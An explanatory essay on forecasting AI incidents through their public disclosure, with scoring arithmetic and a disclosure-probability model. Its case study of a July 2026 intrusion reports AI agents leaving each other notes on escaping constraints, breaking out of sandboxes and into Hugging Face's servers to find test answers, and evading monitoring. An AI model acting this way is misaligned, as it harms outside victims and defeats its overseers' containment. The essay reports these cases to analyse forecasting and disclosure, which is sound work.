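# Forecasting public disclosure of AI incidents instead of the incidents themselves

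## Hidden events, public disclosures and how forecasting questions are settled

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system does harm or comes close to it. Examples include a driverless car hitting a cyclist, a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, and a software agent (an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) logging in to a machine without permission. Passers-by see the car crash, but the only record of the login may be on the servers of the company that ran the agent, so nobody outside the company may ever hear of it.

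Forecasters can ask whether such a login will happen, but they may never learn the answer. Asking whether someone will publicly report it gets them an answer on schedule, though to a somewhat different question.

### Resolution and scoring

A forecasting question describes a possible future event and sets a deadline, and forecasters answer with a probability. Metaculus, a large forecasting website, combines its users' answers into a median that gives recent answers more weight. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Manifold, people buy and sell shares that pay out if the event occurs, and the share price serves as the probability.

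Every question comes with resolution criteria, which state in advance what will count as a yes. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Only the site's administrators can settle, or "resolve", a question on Metaculus. They can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous (the facts remain too unclear) or Annulled (the facts are clear, but an assumption behind the question failed). Forecasters receive scores on such a question only if it resolves as Yes or No.

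Scoring a forecast requires a known outcome, because a probability can't be right or wrong on its own. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. If a forecaster says 30% and the event occurs, the score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If it doesn't occur, the score is (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. When the outcome is unknown, there is no way to tell which of the two scores the 30% forecast should get, though there are substitutes, such as scoring forecasters against one another's answers.

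The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening, and says so, expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, and any other answer makes the expected score worse. But a score on one question is weak evidence of skill, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write and settle 1,499 questions about late 2025. Their best forecasting model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.134 and GPT-5 averaged 0.149. Detecting a gap that small requires a great many settled questions, and a question that nobody can settle doesn't add to that number.

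### Two versions of one question

The question "Will an AI system, acting on its own, break into another organisation's computers by 31 December?" is about a latent event, which is the incident itself, whether or not the public ever learns of it. Forecasters could instead be asked "Will the developer or a credible news outlet report by 31 December that an AI system did so?" This question is about a disclosure event, which is a public statement, report or record of an incident that meets the question's stated criteria.

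Question writers have faced this choice for years. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, includes a question on how many AI labs will have let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with a project for evaluating models, examine a model before its commercial release. The list marks this question as possibly unresolvable. The next entry is the same question, except that it counts the labs that "will publicly be known" to have done so, and the list marks it as suitable for a forecasting tournament.

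Metaculus has hosted both kinds of question about AI break-ins. *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) is about the date of the event itself, and in July 2025 its 14 forecasters had a median of July 2028. *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) was about whether a report would appear before 2025. Its 29 forecasters put the chance at 5%, and it resolved No. The two forecasts don't measure the gap between event and disclosure, because the questions also differ in time span and in wording beyond the word "reported". The second question is much easier to settle, because an administrator only has to look for a report.

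The disclosure question is more convenient, but its answer depends both on how often AI systems break into things and on how often somebody finds out and says so. If a developer begins to publish its internal investigations, the disclosure forecast should go up even if its models behave as before, and it should go down if the developer stops looking for incidents.

The two answers can also differ because of timing. The software developer Willison (2026) relayed on his blog a report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, during a test by the security company Irregular. Google confirmed the hacks only months later. If the deadline had been 30 June, the answer to the latent question would have been yes, but a disclosure question that depended on Google's confirmation would have resolved No.

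### The filters between an incident and the public record

Delay is one of several reasons an incident can fail to show up. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six successive filters that an incident must pass to enter a public incident database. An incident must pass the same filters to count towards a disclosure question, except that whoever settles the question applies the last two. The invented break-ins in this table would each count as a yes to the latent question above, but each drops out at a different point.

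| Filter | What has to happen | A break-in that goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone is able to notice it | An agent guesses the password to a small firm's file server, copies a folder and leaves. The server keeps no record of logins. |
| Attribution | Someone recognises the harm as an AI failure | The firm's administrator notices the missing password protection and blames a former employee. |
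| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | An engineer at the developer sees what the agent did, shrugs and reruns the test. The logs expire after 30 days. |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The developer's security team writes a full account. The developer pays the victim, and both sign a confidentiality agreement. |
| Capture | The database, or the person settling the question, picks up the report | A regional newspaper in Brazil runs the story. The person settling the question searches only in English. |
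| Scope | The report fits the definition in use | A national newspaper describes hackers "using AI". The criteria require a report that the AI acted on its own. |

Incidents are hard to detect, even for a company that holds all the logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that no single actor can see every possible sign of harm, and that the volume of automated alerts grows with the systems that produce them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its past evaluation runs and found three incidents, about one per 47,000 runs, in which its model Claude had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to production infrastructure.

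The public record consists mostly of incidents that outsiders noticed. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws largely on news articles, and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Because this figure covers only incidents that passed all six filters, it can't show whether companies miss most incidents or catch many and fix them quietly. Incidents fixed quietly don't enter the database, which probably under-represents them, according to the study.

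Losses compound across successive filters. If 80% of incidents get through each of six filters, only about 26% get through all six, so most incidents stay hidden even when the odds at each stage are fairly good. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic, English-language harms with an obvious AI role to get through most easily, and slow, diffuse harms to get through least, particularly where someone has a reason to keep quiet. A break-in by a test agent probably falls somewhere in the middle, because it is dramatic enough for newspapers to cover, but the people best placed to report it work for the company it would embarrass.

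### The chance of a disclosure

One equation connects the two versions of the question:

q = p·d + (1 − p)·f

- **q** is the chance that at least one qualifying disclosure appears by the deadline. A disclosure question asks for this number.
- **p** is the chance that at least one latent event occurs by the deadline. A latent question asks for this one.
- **d**, the disclosure probability, is the chance of at least one qualifying disclosure by the deadline, given that at least one latent event occurred.
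- **f**, the false-disclosure probability, is the chance of a qualifying disclosure although no latent event occurred.

The equation adds the probabilities of the two ways a disclosure can happen. Either the event happens and is disclosed, with probability p·d, or it doesn't happen and a qualifying report appears anyway, with probability (1 − p)·f. A false disclosure can be an honest mistake. For example, a newspaper might attribute a human hacker's intrusion to an AI, and the correction might come after the question has closed.

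If p = 0.40, d = 0.25 and f = 0.02, then q = 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.112, so a forecaster who thinks a break-in has a 40% chance of happening should put about 11% on the disclosure question. In a much safer world with much more open companies, where p = 0.10, d = 0.94 and f is the same, q = 0.10 × 0.94 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.112. The disclosure forecast is the same in both worlds even though a break-in is four times as likely in the first, so anyone who wants to get from q back to p needs separate estimates of d and f.

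The two forecasts are equal for every value of p only if d is 1 and f is 0, meaning that every event is disclosed in time and nobody reports an event that didn't occur. If d and f were equal, a disclosure would be just as likely with or without an event, so it would carry no information about whether one had occurred.

Because d refers to the whole period and requires only one disclosure, it differs from the share of incidents that become public. If three break-ins occur and each has an independent 25% chance of becoming public before the deadline, the chance that at least one becomes public is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. So d tends to rise with the number of incidents, even if companies are no more forthcoming about any one of them.

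### What a "No" usually means

The difference between an incident and its disclosure also matters for questions without a word like "reported" in them, because the people who settle questions can seldom check anything beyond the public record.

The platforms' rules tend to favor questions that can be settled from public sources. According to a 2024 copy of Metaculus' *Question Writing* guide, the site rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it judges the question important enough. That is too little time to investigate a company's servers. Polymarket's *Resolution Sources* page lists three bases for settling a market: a single source, a set of acceptable sources, or "a consensus of credible reporting". On the third basis, a market on whether something will happen pays out according to whether credible outlets say that it happened.

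A forecasting question can require incidents to be confirmed even when its title mentions only whether they occur. In Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, the definition of a cybersecurity incident includes the condition that AI "must be confirmed as direct cause", so a real incident doesn't count if AI's role is unconfirmed.

More often, nobody writes the condition down, and the question resolves No when no report appears. Bosse and colleagues found that many of their questions could resolve No only if someone established that an event had not happened. They consider a lack of reports good enough for very prominent events, such as an American attack on Greenland, which the world would certainly hear about. It is not good enough for obscure ones. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, and the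 AI agents got it wrong after their web searches found no sign of the additions. A patient person could have checked the public sanctions list, but there is usually no list to check for an agent's behaviour on a company's private network.

Metaculus has a rule that could prevent this. Its administrators may resolve a question as Ambiguous if the available material lacks the information needed to answer it. But public information about events inside companies is normally missing, whether or not anything happened. If administrators applied the rule strictly, nearly every latent question without a public report would resolve as Ambiguous, and its forecasters would go unscored. Resolving such a question as No allows it to be scored, but treats an event that isn't known to have happened as one that didn't happen.

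Forecasters who expect that default have a reason to adjust to it. In the earlier example, the chance of a break-in is 40% and the chance of a disclosure is 11.2%. If a latent question there resolves Yes only when a report turns up, a forecaster who answers the question as written says 40% and can expect a Brier score of 0.112 × 0.36 + 0.888 × 0.16, or about 0.18. One who says 11.2% can expect about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does better by predicting the report instead of the event named in the title. The published number on such a question may therefore be an estimate of q even though the title is about p, or a blend of the two if only some of the forecasters have adjusted.

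The opposite confusion can also occur, even when the wording is careful. The Metaculus question about a break-in before 2025 asked only whether an AI system would "be reported" to have gained access, but Metaculus printed "Did this actually happen? No" next to the result.

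## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: the gap between event and disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and broke in to look for the answers, though nobody had told them to. Both companies have since published dated accounts, so readers can compare what had happened by a given day with what an outsider could have known that day.

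### What happened, and who knew

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The agents worked in sandboxes (sealed-off virtual computers), but they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it to exchange messages.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, then used it to reach the open internet | A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May | 5 August |
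| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advised that the test could go on | 26 August |
| 4–5 July | The agents overloaded Artifactory, and responders found a takeover of its administrator controls | OpenAI's security responders | 5 August |
| 8–9 July | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud company | Nobody, as far as the companies' accounts show | 21 July for the escape, 28 July for the Modal customer |
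| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production servers | Hugging Face, from about 13 July | 16 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the intruder to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 21 July |

OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post accompanying the report, that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board, although one of its teams had seen an agent using it in late May. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day or so the agents were online again.

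Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", but could not say which model powered the system or who was running it. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to activity by its own agents in Artifactory, but they did not connect it to the breach. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, still not realising that the agents had carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because the intruder had stolen them.

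The press account differs slightly. According to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), OpenAI staff spotted signs of an escape over the weekend of 18–19 July, and the companies first discussed the hack around 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI. The two accounts are mostly consistent if OpenAI found the escape that weekend and identified the victim on Monday. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

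### Four wordings and four closing dates

Suppose a forecasting site had been running four questions about an AI agent breaking into another organisation's computers. The questions differ only in what must be true by the closing date.

| What must be true | 15 July | 17 July | 22 July | 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event occurred | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any party reported it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
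| A report named the developer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The developer acknowledged it | No | No | Yes | Yes |

On 15 July the intrusion had been over for two days. Hugging Face knew about it but had not yet disclosed it, and OpenAI didn't know. The Yes in the top row is therefore correct, but an administrator working from the public record would have ruled No. A forecaster who had put 90% on the event would have received a Brier score of 0.81 instead of the 0.01 from a correct ruling.

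By 17 July, Hugging Face's notice satisfied "any party reported it" but not the last two rows. Hugging Face could not name the developer, and the developer could not acknowledge the attack because it didn't know the attack was its own.

Even the Yes in the second row depends on the question's wording. If the question had required a news report and been settled from Axios, the answer would have been No, because Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) did not appear until 20 July. Hugging Face also could not rule out that a person had launched the agents, so an open question about an AI "independently" gaining access would have been hard to settle until OpenAI gave its explanation. The Metaculus question with that wording had closed long before.

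That happened on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to its own models. The last two rows change at the same time because the developer named itself. They would change at different times if an outsider named the developer first, as researchers did in September in a case involving a German wiki.

Between 22 July and 31 August, nothing changes for the Hugging Face intrusion itself, but much changes for events before it. OpenAI's technical report revealed that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload had used other people's exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. A question about unauthorised use of outsiders' accounts, closing on 30 June, should have resolved Yes, but the public could not have known that until August.

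### If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI

The events of May and early July are the closest thing to a test of what happens when no victim complains. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the message board for 85 days after the first note, or about the outage for 32 days. On 6 July it privately told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about a security flaw. Its public statement of 21 July mentioned neither the message board nor the outage.

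The story first came out in late July, when people familiar with the matter told Reuters that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. On 5 August, OpenAI staff described the events in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, which Willison (2026) turned into a written chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. By then the Hugging Face intrusion was world news, and reporters were asking how it had started. Without the intrusion, the delays would probably have been longer than 85 and 32 days.

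According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI described on 20 July how an internal model had found a hole in its sandbox in order to open a public request on the code-sharing site GitHub, despite instructions to post only to Slack. No outside organisation had been complaining about the incident, so the probability that OpenAI would disclose an internal escape isn't zero. But OpenAI could choose which example to publish, and an administrator-level takeover of its own package service is more embarrassing. If the agents had gone no further than that takeover, the public would probably not have heard of it by the end of August, though it might have leaked or appeared in a research paper later.

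An outside victim makes disclosure more likely because a second organisation holds evidence and has its own reasons to publish. Hugging Face needed its users to replace their access tokens, and it could hardly ask them to without saying why. If a developer has a 20% chance of disclosing an incident and the victim independently has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one of them discloses it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The true figure may be higher, since a developer gains less from silence when it expects the victim to disclose.

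Many victims never notice an intrusion, though. When Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, the two it could reach had not detected anything. Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It used AI to sift its security alerts and reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The small firm in the earlier example, with its unprotected file server, would add very little to the probability of disclosure.

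### One disclosure leads to another

Within weeks of OpenAI's statement, other developers were reporting similar incidents, many of them older than the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Incident | When it happened | First public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | After 31 August | At least 7 months |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April at the earliest | 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest |
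| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From 24 May | 4 September | 103 days |
| OpenAI agents break into a Modal customer's application | 9 July | 28 July | 19 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 attacks a software project during a British government test | July | 4 August | Under 5 weeks |

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its old test runs on 23 July because of what OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. Anthropic had found all three Claude incidents by the next day. It disclosed them on 30 July and urged other labs to search too.

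That search missed the January incident. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group that was to review the first three incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Each round of scrutiny led to the next, and without the earlier rounds, probably no one would have looked for the January incident.

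Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported its own case on 4 August.

Outsiders started searching too. Researchers connected with the nonprofit Nightingale told Reuters that they were searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents in late August when they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German programming site. According to the technology site tbreak, the first successful edit to a group of German wikis was made on 24 May. Five days after the researchers' report came out, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described further discoveries.

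Part of the explanation must be that the incidents themselves came in a cluster. Several labs' models became good at hacking at about the same time, and the labs share contractors. The security company Irregular, for example, was involved in all four Claude incidents and in the Gemini break-ins of May. But the events in the table are spread from January to July, and none was reported until 16 July. Clustering can't explain why the older ones weren't reported sooner.

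One disclosure does not always make a company more willing to make the next, since a company in the middle of one scandal has an obvious reason not to start another. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki takeover only after Reuters had reported it. Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It had already sent a report to the European Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. Two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI about similar cases and received no answer.

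Dependence of this kind changes the arithmetic of disclosure. In the earlier example of three break-ins, each with a 25% chance of becoming public, the chance of at least one disclosure was 58%. That assumed that the three were independent. Suppose instead that in one year out of three, some scandal sets everybody searching, and each incident then has a 65% chance of coming out. In the other two years the chance is 5%. The average is still 25%:

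(1/3) × 0.65 + (2/3) × 0.05 = 0.25

But the chance of at least one disclosure falls to 41%, and the chance of all three rises from about 2% to 9%. Years with no disclosures and years with many are both more common than the independent model predicts.

A forecaster should therefore raise the odds of further disclosures after the first big one, but be slow to conclude that incidents have become more frequent. Five reports after an industry-wide search partly reflect the search. Counts can also rise because the same incident is recorded more than once. The OECD's public monitor covers the wiki takeover in both *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), the second of which also covers the Hugging Face attack.

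### Deadlines that come too soon

Disclosure delay, the time between an incident and its first qualifying disclosure, lowers forecasts most when the deadline is near. An incident on the last day of a question's window must become public within hours to count.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose an incident is equally likely on any day of a window of W days, and every incident eventually comes out after a random delay that averages m days and follows an exponential distribution (most delays are short and a few are very long). The share of incidents that are public when the window closes is then

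1 − (m/W) × (1 − e^(−W/m))

With an average disclosure delay of 30 days, a 30-day question catches 37% of incidents and a one-year question catches 92%, even if companies are equally forthcoming in both cases. Part of the gap between a low monthly forecast and a high yearly one is therefore due to delay, which a reader could mistake for forecasters expecting trouble later in the year.

Thirty days may be too optimistic. The table leaves out incidents that are still hidden, so its delays are shorter on average than those of all incidents would be.

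A reporting period lets a question cover incidents up to one date and accept reports up to a later one. In the model, waiting G more days multiplies the missing share by e^(−G/m), so sixty extra days cut it from 63% to about 9%. A week would have been enough for the Hugging Face intrusion. With an event window ending on 15 July and reports accepted until 22 July, all four wordings resolve Yes. The wiki takeover needs a longer period. With an event window ending on 30 June, a 60-day reporting period would have closed on 29 August, six days before the researchers published, but a 90-day period would have caught it. Neither would have caught the January incident. The drawback of a reporting period is that forecasters wait longer for their scores, and traders on a market have money tied up in the meantime.

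**Later re-resolution.** The site settles the question on time and changes the answer if new facts emerge. Of the three remedies, only this one could have caught the January incident in a question about January without a very long wait for the first ruling. It works tolerably when forecasters compete for points, which a site can recalculate, but a market that has already paid out can't easily get the money back from the winners. Almost all corrections would also change a No to a Yes, because hardly anything could later prove that no agent broke into anything. The proportion of Yes answers therefore rises for as long as the staff keep checking.

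A question dated by disclosure counts reports published in the window, whenever the incidents took place. It can be resolved as soon as the window closes and doesn't have to be reopened when older incidents surface. If the incident rate λ and the reporting fraction r are both steady, old incidents that surface during the window make up for new ones that don't, and the expected number of individual incidents becoming public is r × λ. The reporting fraction was far from steady in the summer of 2026. A question about July would have counted break-ins from April or later that became public only because Anthropic looked for them.

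The reporting period is the best of these for someone who wants to know what AI systems did in a given period, and the cases above suggest it should last at least 90 days. Dating by disclosure suits people who need to prepare for the news itself, such as a company's press office or a legislator's staff. Re-resolution is worth adding for research datasets, which have no payouts to reverse.

### The question about stolen weights

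Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"…* is about whether the agents in the July incident copied any of OpenAI's model weights out of the company. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. In September 2026 the forecast was 7%, based on 14 forecasters. The question runs until the end of December, so the forecast may have changed since.

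The 7% is the probability that the agents took weights, that somebody found evidence of it, and that a confirmation appears before 1 January 2027. The theft must be part of the July incident, so weights taken by the agents on the German wiki wouldn't count. Nor would it count if the July agents could have reached the weights but didn't take them. The title doesn't specify who must confirm the theft. The disclosure probability is lower if only OpenAI's confirmation counts than if a well-sourced news story is enough.

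There is no public sign of such a theft. OpenAI's list of key technical events from April to 20 July doesn't include one. It does include agents reading 956 stored secrets and gaining root access to a server in OpenAI's research environment on 19 July. OpenAI later locked away the weights of the model most responsible, but it did this to contain the model.

Outside review by METR and the research group Redwood Research covered only events between 7 and 13 July, at OpenAI's request, according to Fortune (2026). The agents' deepest access to OpenAI's own systems came six days after that period ended. Confirmation therefore depends heavily on OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

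Ignoring false confirmations, the forecast is the chance of a theft multiplied by the chance that a theft would be confirmed in time. The published 7% is therefore compatible with a 7% chance of theft if forecasters thought confirmation was certain, 14% if they thought it had a 50% chance, and 35% if they thought it had a 20% chance.

A No at the end of the year would be similarly hard to interpret. It could mean that the agents took nothing, that they took something and left no trace in the logs, or that OpenAI was still investigating. The deadline is less than five and a half months after 19 July, and the January break-in by Claude took longer than that to become public, even though Anthropic had the transcripts all along.

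## The market on stolen model weights: from the chance of an announcement to the chance of a theft

Manifold's broader question, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…*, resolves YES if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attackers stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. The attack must have happened after the market opened, around late 2023. The price was 41% in early May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so it has probably moved since.

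A newspaper story about a theft wouldn't be enough to resolve the market to "yes" unless the company confirmed it. The 41% is therefore an estimate of q, the chance of a disclosure, not of p, the chance of a theft.

Thefts that have already happened count too. If someone copied a model in 2024 and the company admitted it in December 2026, the market would pay out. So p is the chance of at least one theft over about three years, and it doesn't measure how many there were.

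Metaculus has hosted a version that doesn't require an announcement. It is about whether the weights of any frontier lab's system will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030, and is listed in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a collaboration with writers at Vox.

### A bot's case against an announcement

A program that trades on Manifold estimated the chance of an announcement at 18% and bet 78 mana, Manifold's play money, against it. That bet moved this market's price from 43.3% to 39.6%, so traders haven't staked much on the 41%.

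The bot gave several reasons:

- The closest any of the four labs had come to a qualifying disclosure was in April 2026, when outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that they had not taken the weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the outsiders got in through a contractor's access on the day of the model's limited release.
- OpenAI and Anthropic were complaining about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A distiller never needs the weights.
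- Voluntary agreements with the US government were pushing the labs to protect their weights better.
- The main precedent for a lab's disclosure of a breach, at OpenAI in 2023, involved an internal discussion forum.

An earlier comment gave a chance of about 25%. The same bot probably wrote it, because the comment's stake of 62 mana and the later stake of 78 add up to the 140 that the bot reported holding. The comment listed three hurdles: the attackers have to succeed, they have to take weights and not just code or documents, and the company has to announce the theft. It added that companies have "every incentive to downplay or not disclose breaches."

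The first two hurdles make up p, and the third is d. The bot didn't put a number on any of them, but its reasons seem to support less than a 25% chance of an announcement. It cited a forecast that China would first succeed in stealing weights in early 2027, after the market closes. If p is 30% given that forecast, and d is 40% given the incentive to keep quiet, the chance of an announcement is 12%. To get to 25% with the same d, the bot would need a 62.5% chance of a theft.

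### Solving for the chance of a theft

The equation for a disclosure forecast was q = p·d + (1 − p)·f. Subtracting f from both sides leaves q − f = p·(d − f), so

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

If no lab ever announces a theft that didn't happen, f is 0 and the equation becomes p = q/d. The table shows p for the bot's 18% and the market's 41%.

| Disclosure probability (d) | Chance of a theft if q = 18% | Chance of a theft if q = 41% |
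|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 46% |
| 60% | 30% | 68% |
| 30% | 60% | Impossible (137%) |

As with the 7% forecast about the July agents, the implied chance of a theft depends heavily on d.

The impossible entry gives a simple consistency check. When f is 0, q can't be higher than d. Someone who thinks labs would disclose a theft only 30% of the time should put at most 30% on a disclosure, even if they are certain that a theft has occurred. A forecaster who gives a q of 41% and a d of 30% therefore has to change at least one of them. When f is above 0 but below d, q has to lie between f and d.

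If f is 0, the probability of a theft is also at least q. An 18% disclosure forecast then implies at least an 18% chance of a theft, whatever the value of d.

Evidence about the labs' security bears mostly on p. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report on how well the two companies protect their weights. Reviews placed both at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had described the most sophisticated government attacks as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

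The gap may last for a while. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that closing it would involve cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting employees' access, which could slow the development of new models. All this makes a very low p hard to defend, though it doesn't prove that anyone has stolen anything.

q shouldn't necessarily go up by as much. Government hackers are better than most at covering their tracks, and they rarely have a reason to tell anyone what they took. The attackers who raise p the most are therefore likely to lower d.

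If a thief publishes the weights, anyone can download them, so the theft becomes public even if the company says nothing. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) was about whether a leak or hack would make the weights of Meta's OPT-175B model public by 2023. Its 57 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and it resolved No. For this kind of theft, the chance of disclosure (d) is close to 1, so the forecast can stand as an estimate of the chance of theft (p).

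So d is an average over different kinds of theft. Suppose criminals and governments are equally likely to be responsible, and labs disclose 90% of thefts by criminals but only 30% of thefts by governments. Then d is 60%, and an 18% disclosure forecast implies a 30% chance of a theft, split equally between the two kinds of attacker.

### What to believe after a "No"

If the market resolves No, a theft becomes less likely than it seemed before, but how much less depends on d. With f at 0, Bayes' rule gives

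P(theft | no disclosure) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The top of the fraction is the chance that a theft happened and stayed hidden. The bottom is the chance of no disclosure for any reason. In 100 equally likely versions of the market's three years, an 18% forecast means that 18 include a disclosure and 82 don't. The fraction is the share of those 82 that contain a theft nobody announced.

| Disclosure probability (d) | Chance of a theft beforehand | Hidden thefts among the 82 | Chance of a theft after a No |
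|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 2 | 2% |
| 60% | 30% | 12 | 15% |
| 30% | 60% | 42 | 51% |

Forecasters in all three rows gave the same forecast and saw the same outcome, so they would all receive the same good Brier score of about 0.03. But after the No, one of them should consider a theft very unlikely and another should think it slightly more likely than not, and we can't use their scores to decide which of them to believe.

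The same reasoning applies before the market closes. Nobody had documented a theft of weights from a major lab in the market's first two and a half years, and the bot counted this as a reason to bet No. If d over that time was 90%, the lack of a documented theft is strong evidence that no theft had happened, because it would be only a tenth as likely after a theft as without one. If d was 30%, it would be 70% as likely, which makes it weak evidence.

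A No also means that any theft that did happen was probably by a government. In the example with criminals and governments, each group commits 15 thefts across the 100 imagined versions. Labs disclose 13.5 of the thefts by criminals and 4.5 of the thefts by governments, so governments are behind 10.5 of the 12 hidden thefts. A security team that took the No as a sign that its defences were working would overestimate them most against governments, its most capable opponents.

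### Forecasters who agree by accident

Averaging can hide the same disagreement. Suppose a trusting forecaster thinks a theft is fairly unlikely (p = 25%) and the lab would probably disclose it (d = 80%). A suspicious forecaster thinks a theft is very likely (p = 80%) and the lab would probably keep it quiet (d = 25%). Both put the chance of a disclosure at 20%.

The trusting forecaster and the suspicious one give the same chance of an announcement, so they have no reason to trade with each other on a prediction market, and on a forecasting site they appear to agree. If the question resolves No, though, the trusting forecaster should put the chance of a theft at about 6% and the suspicious one at 75%.

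Suppose an analyst has the published 20% and a separate survey that asked the same two people for d, the chance that a theft would be announced. Their answers average 52.5%, so the analyst divides 20% by 52.5% and gets a 38% chance of theft. But the two people actually put the chance of theft at 25% and 80%, which average 52.5%.

The mistake is to average before dividing. The mean of the two products is 20%, but multiplying the mean p by the mean d gives 0.525 × 0.525, or about 28%. The results differ because the forecaster with the higher p has the lower d. Dividing the mean q by the mean d underestimates the mean p whenever people who expect more thefts also expect more concealment. That pattern seems likely among people who distrust AI companies in general.

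The analyst can avoid the error by dividing each person's q by that person's own d, then averaging the results. This requires the site to collect both numbers from the same people and keep them together. Even then, neither forecaster believes the average of 52.5%, so publishing both views would be more informative.

Evidence about d would expose the forecasters' disagreement about theft. If both became convinced that d was 50% and kept their views on theft, the trusting one's disclosure forecast would fall to 12.5% and the suspicious one's would rise to 40%, which would give them a reason to trade.

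### Asking for d

The direct approach is to ask, "If attackers steal weights from one of these four labs before 2027, will the lab disclose the theft before 2027?" This question works in a survey, where nobody has to determine the answer.

A conditional market on whether a lab would disclose a theft if one took place works badly. Such a market normally refunds its traders if the condition isn't met, but without a disclosure nobody can tell whether there was a theft. If the site refunds everyone whenever there is no disclosure, the market can only pay out on Yes, and traders should push the price towards 100% however likely they think the labs are to disclose a theft. If the site resolves those cases as No instead, the market becomes another forecast of q, the chance of a disclosure.

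A more modest approach is to ask forecasters for a range for d, the chance that a theft would be publicly disclosed if it happened. A forecaster might give 18% for a disclosure and say that d is probably between 50% and 80%. The chance of a theft is then probably between 22.5% (18% ÷ 80%) and 36% (18% ÷ 50%), which is more useful than a single figure based on an unstated d.

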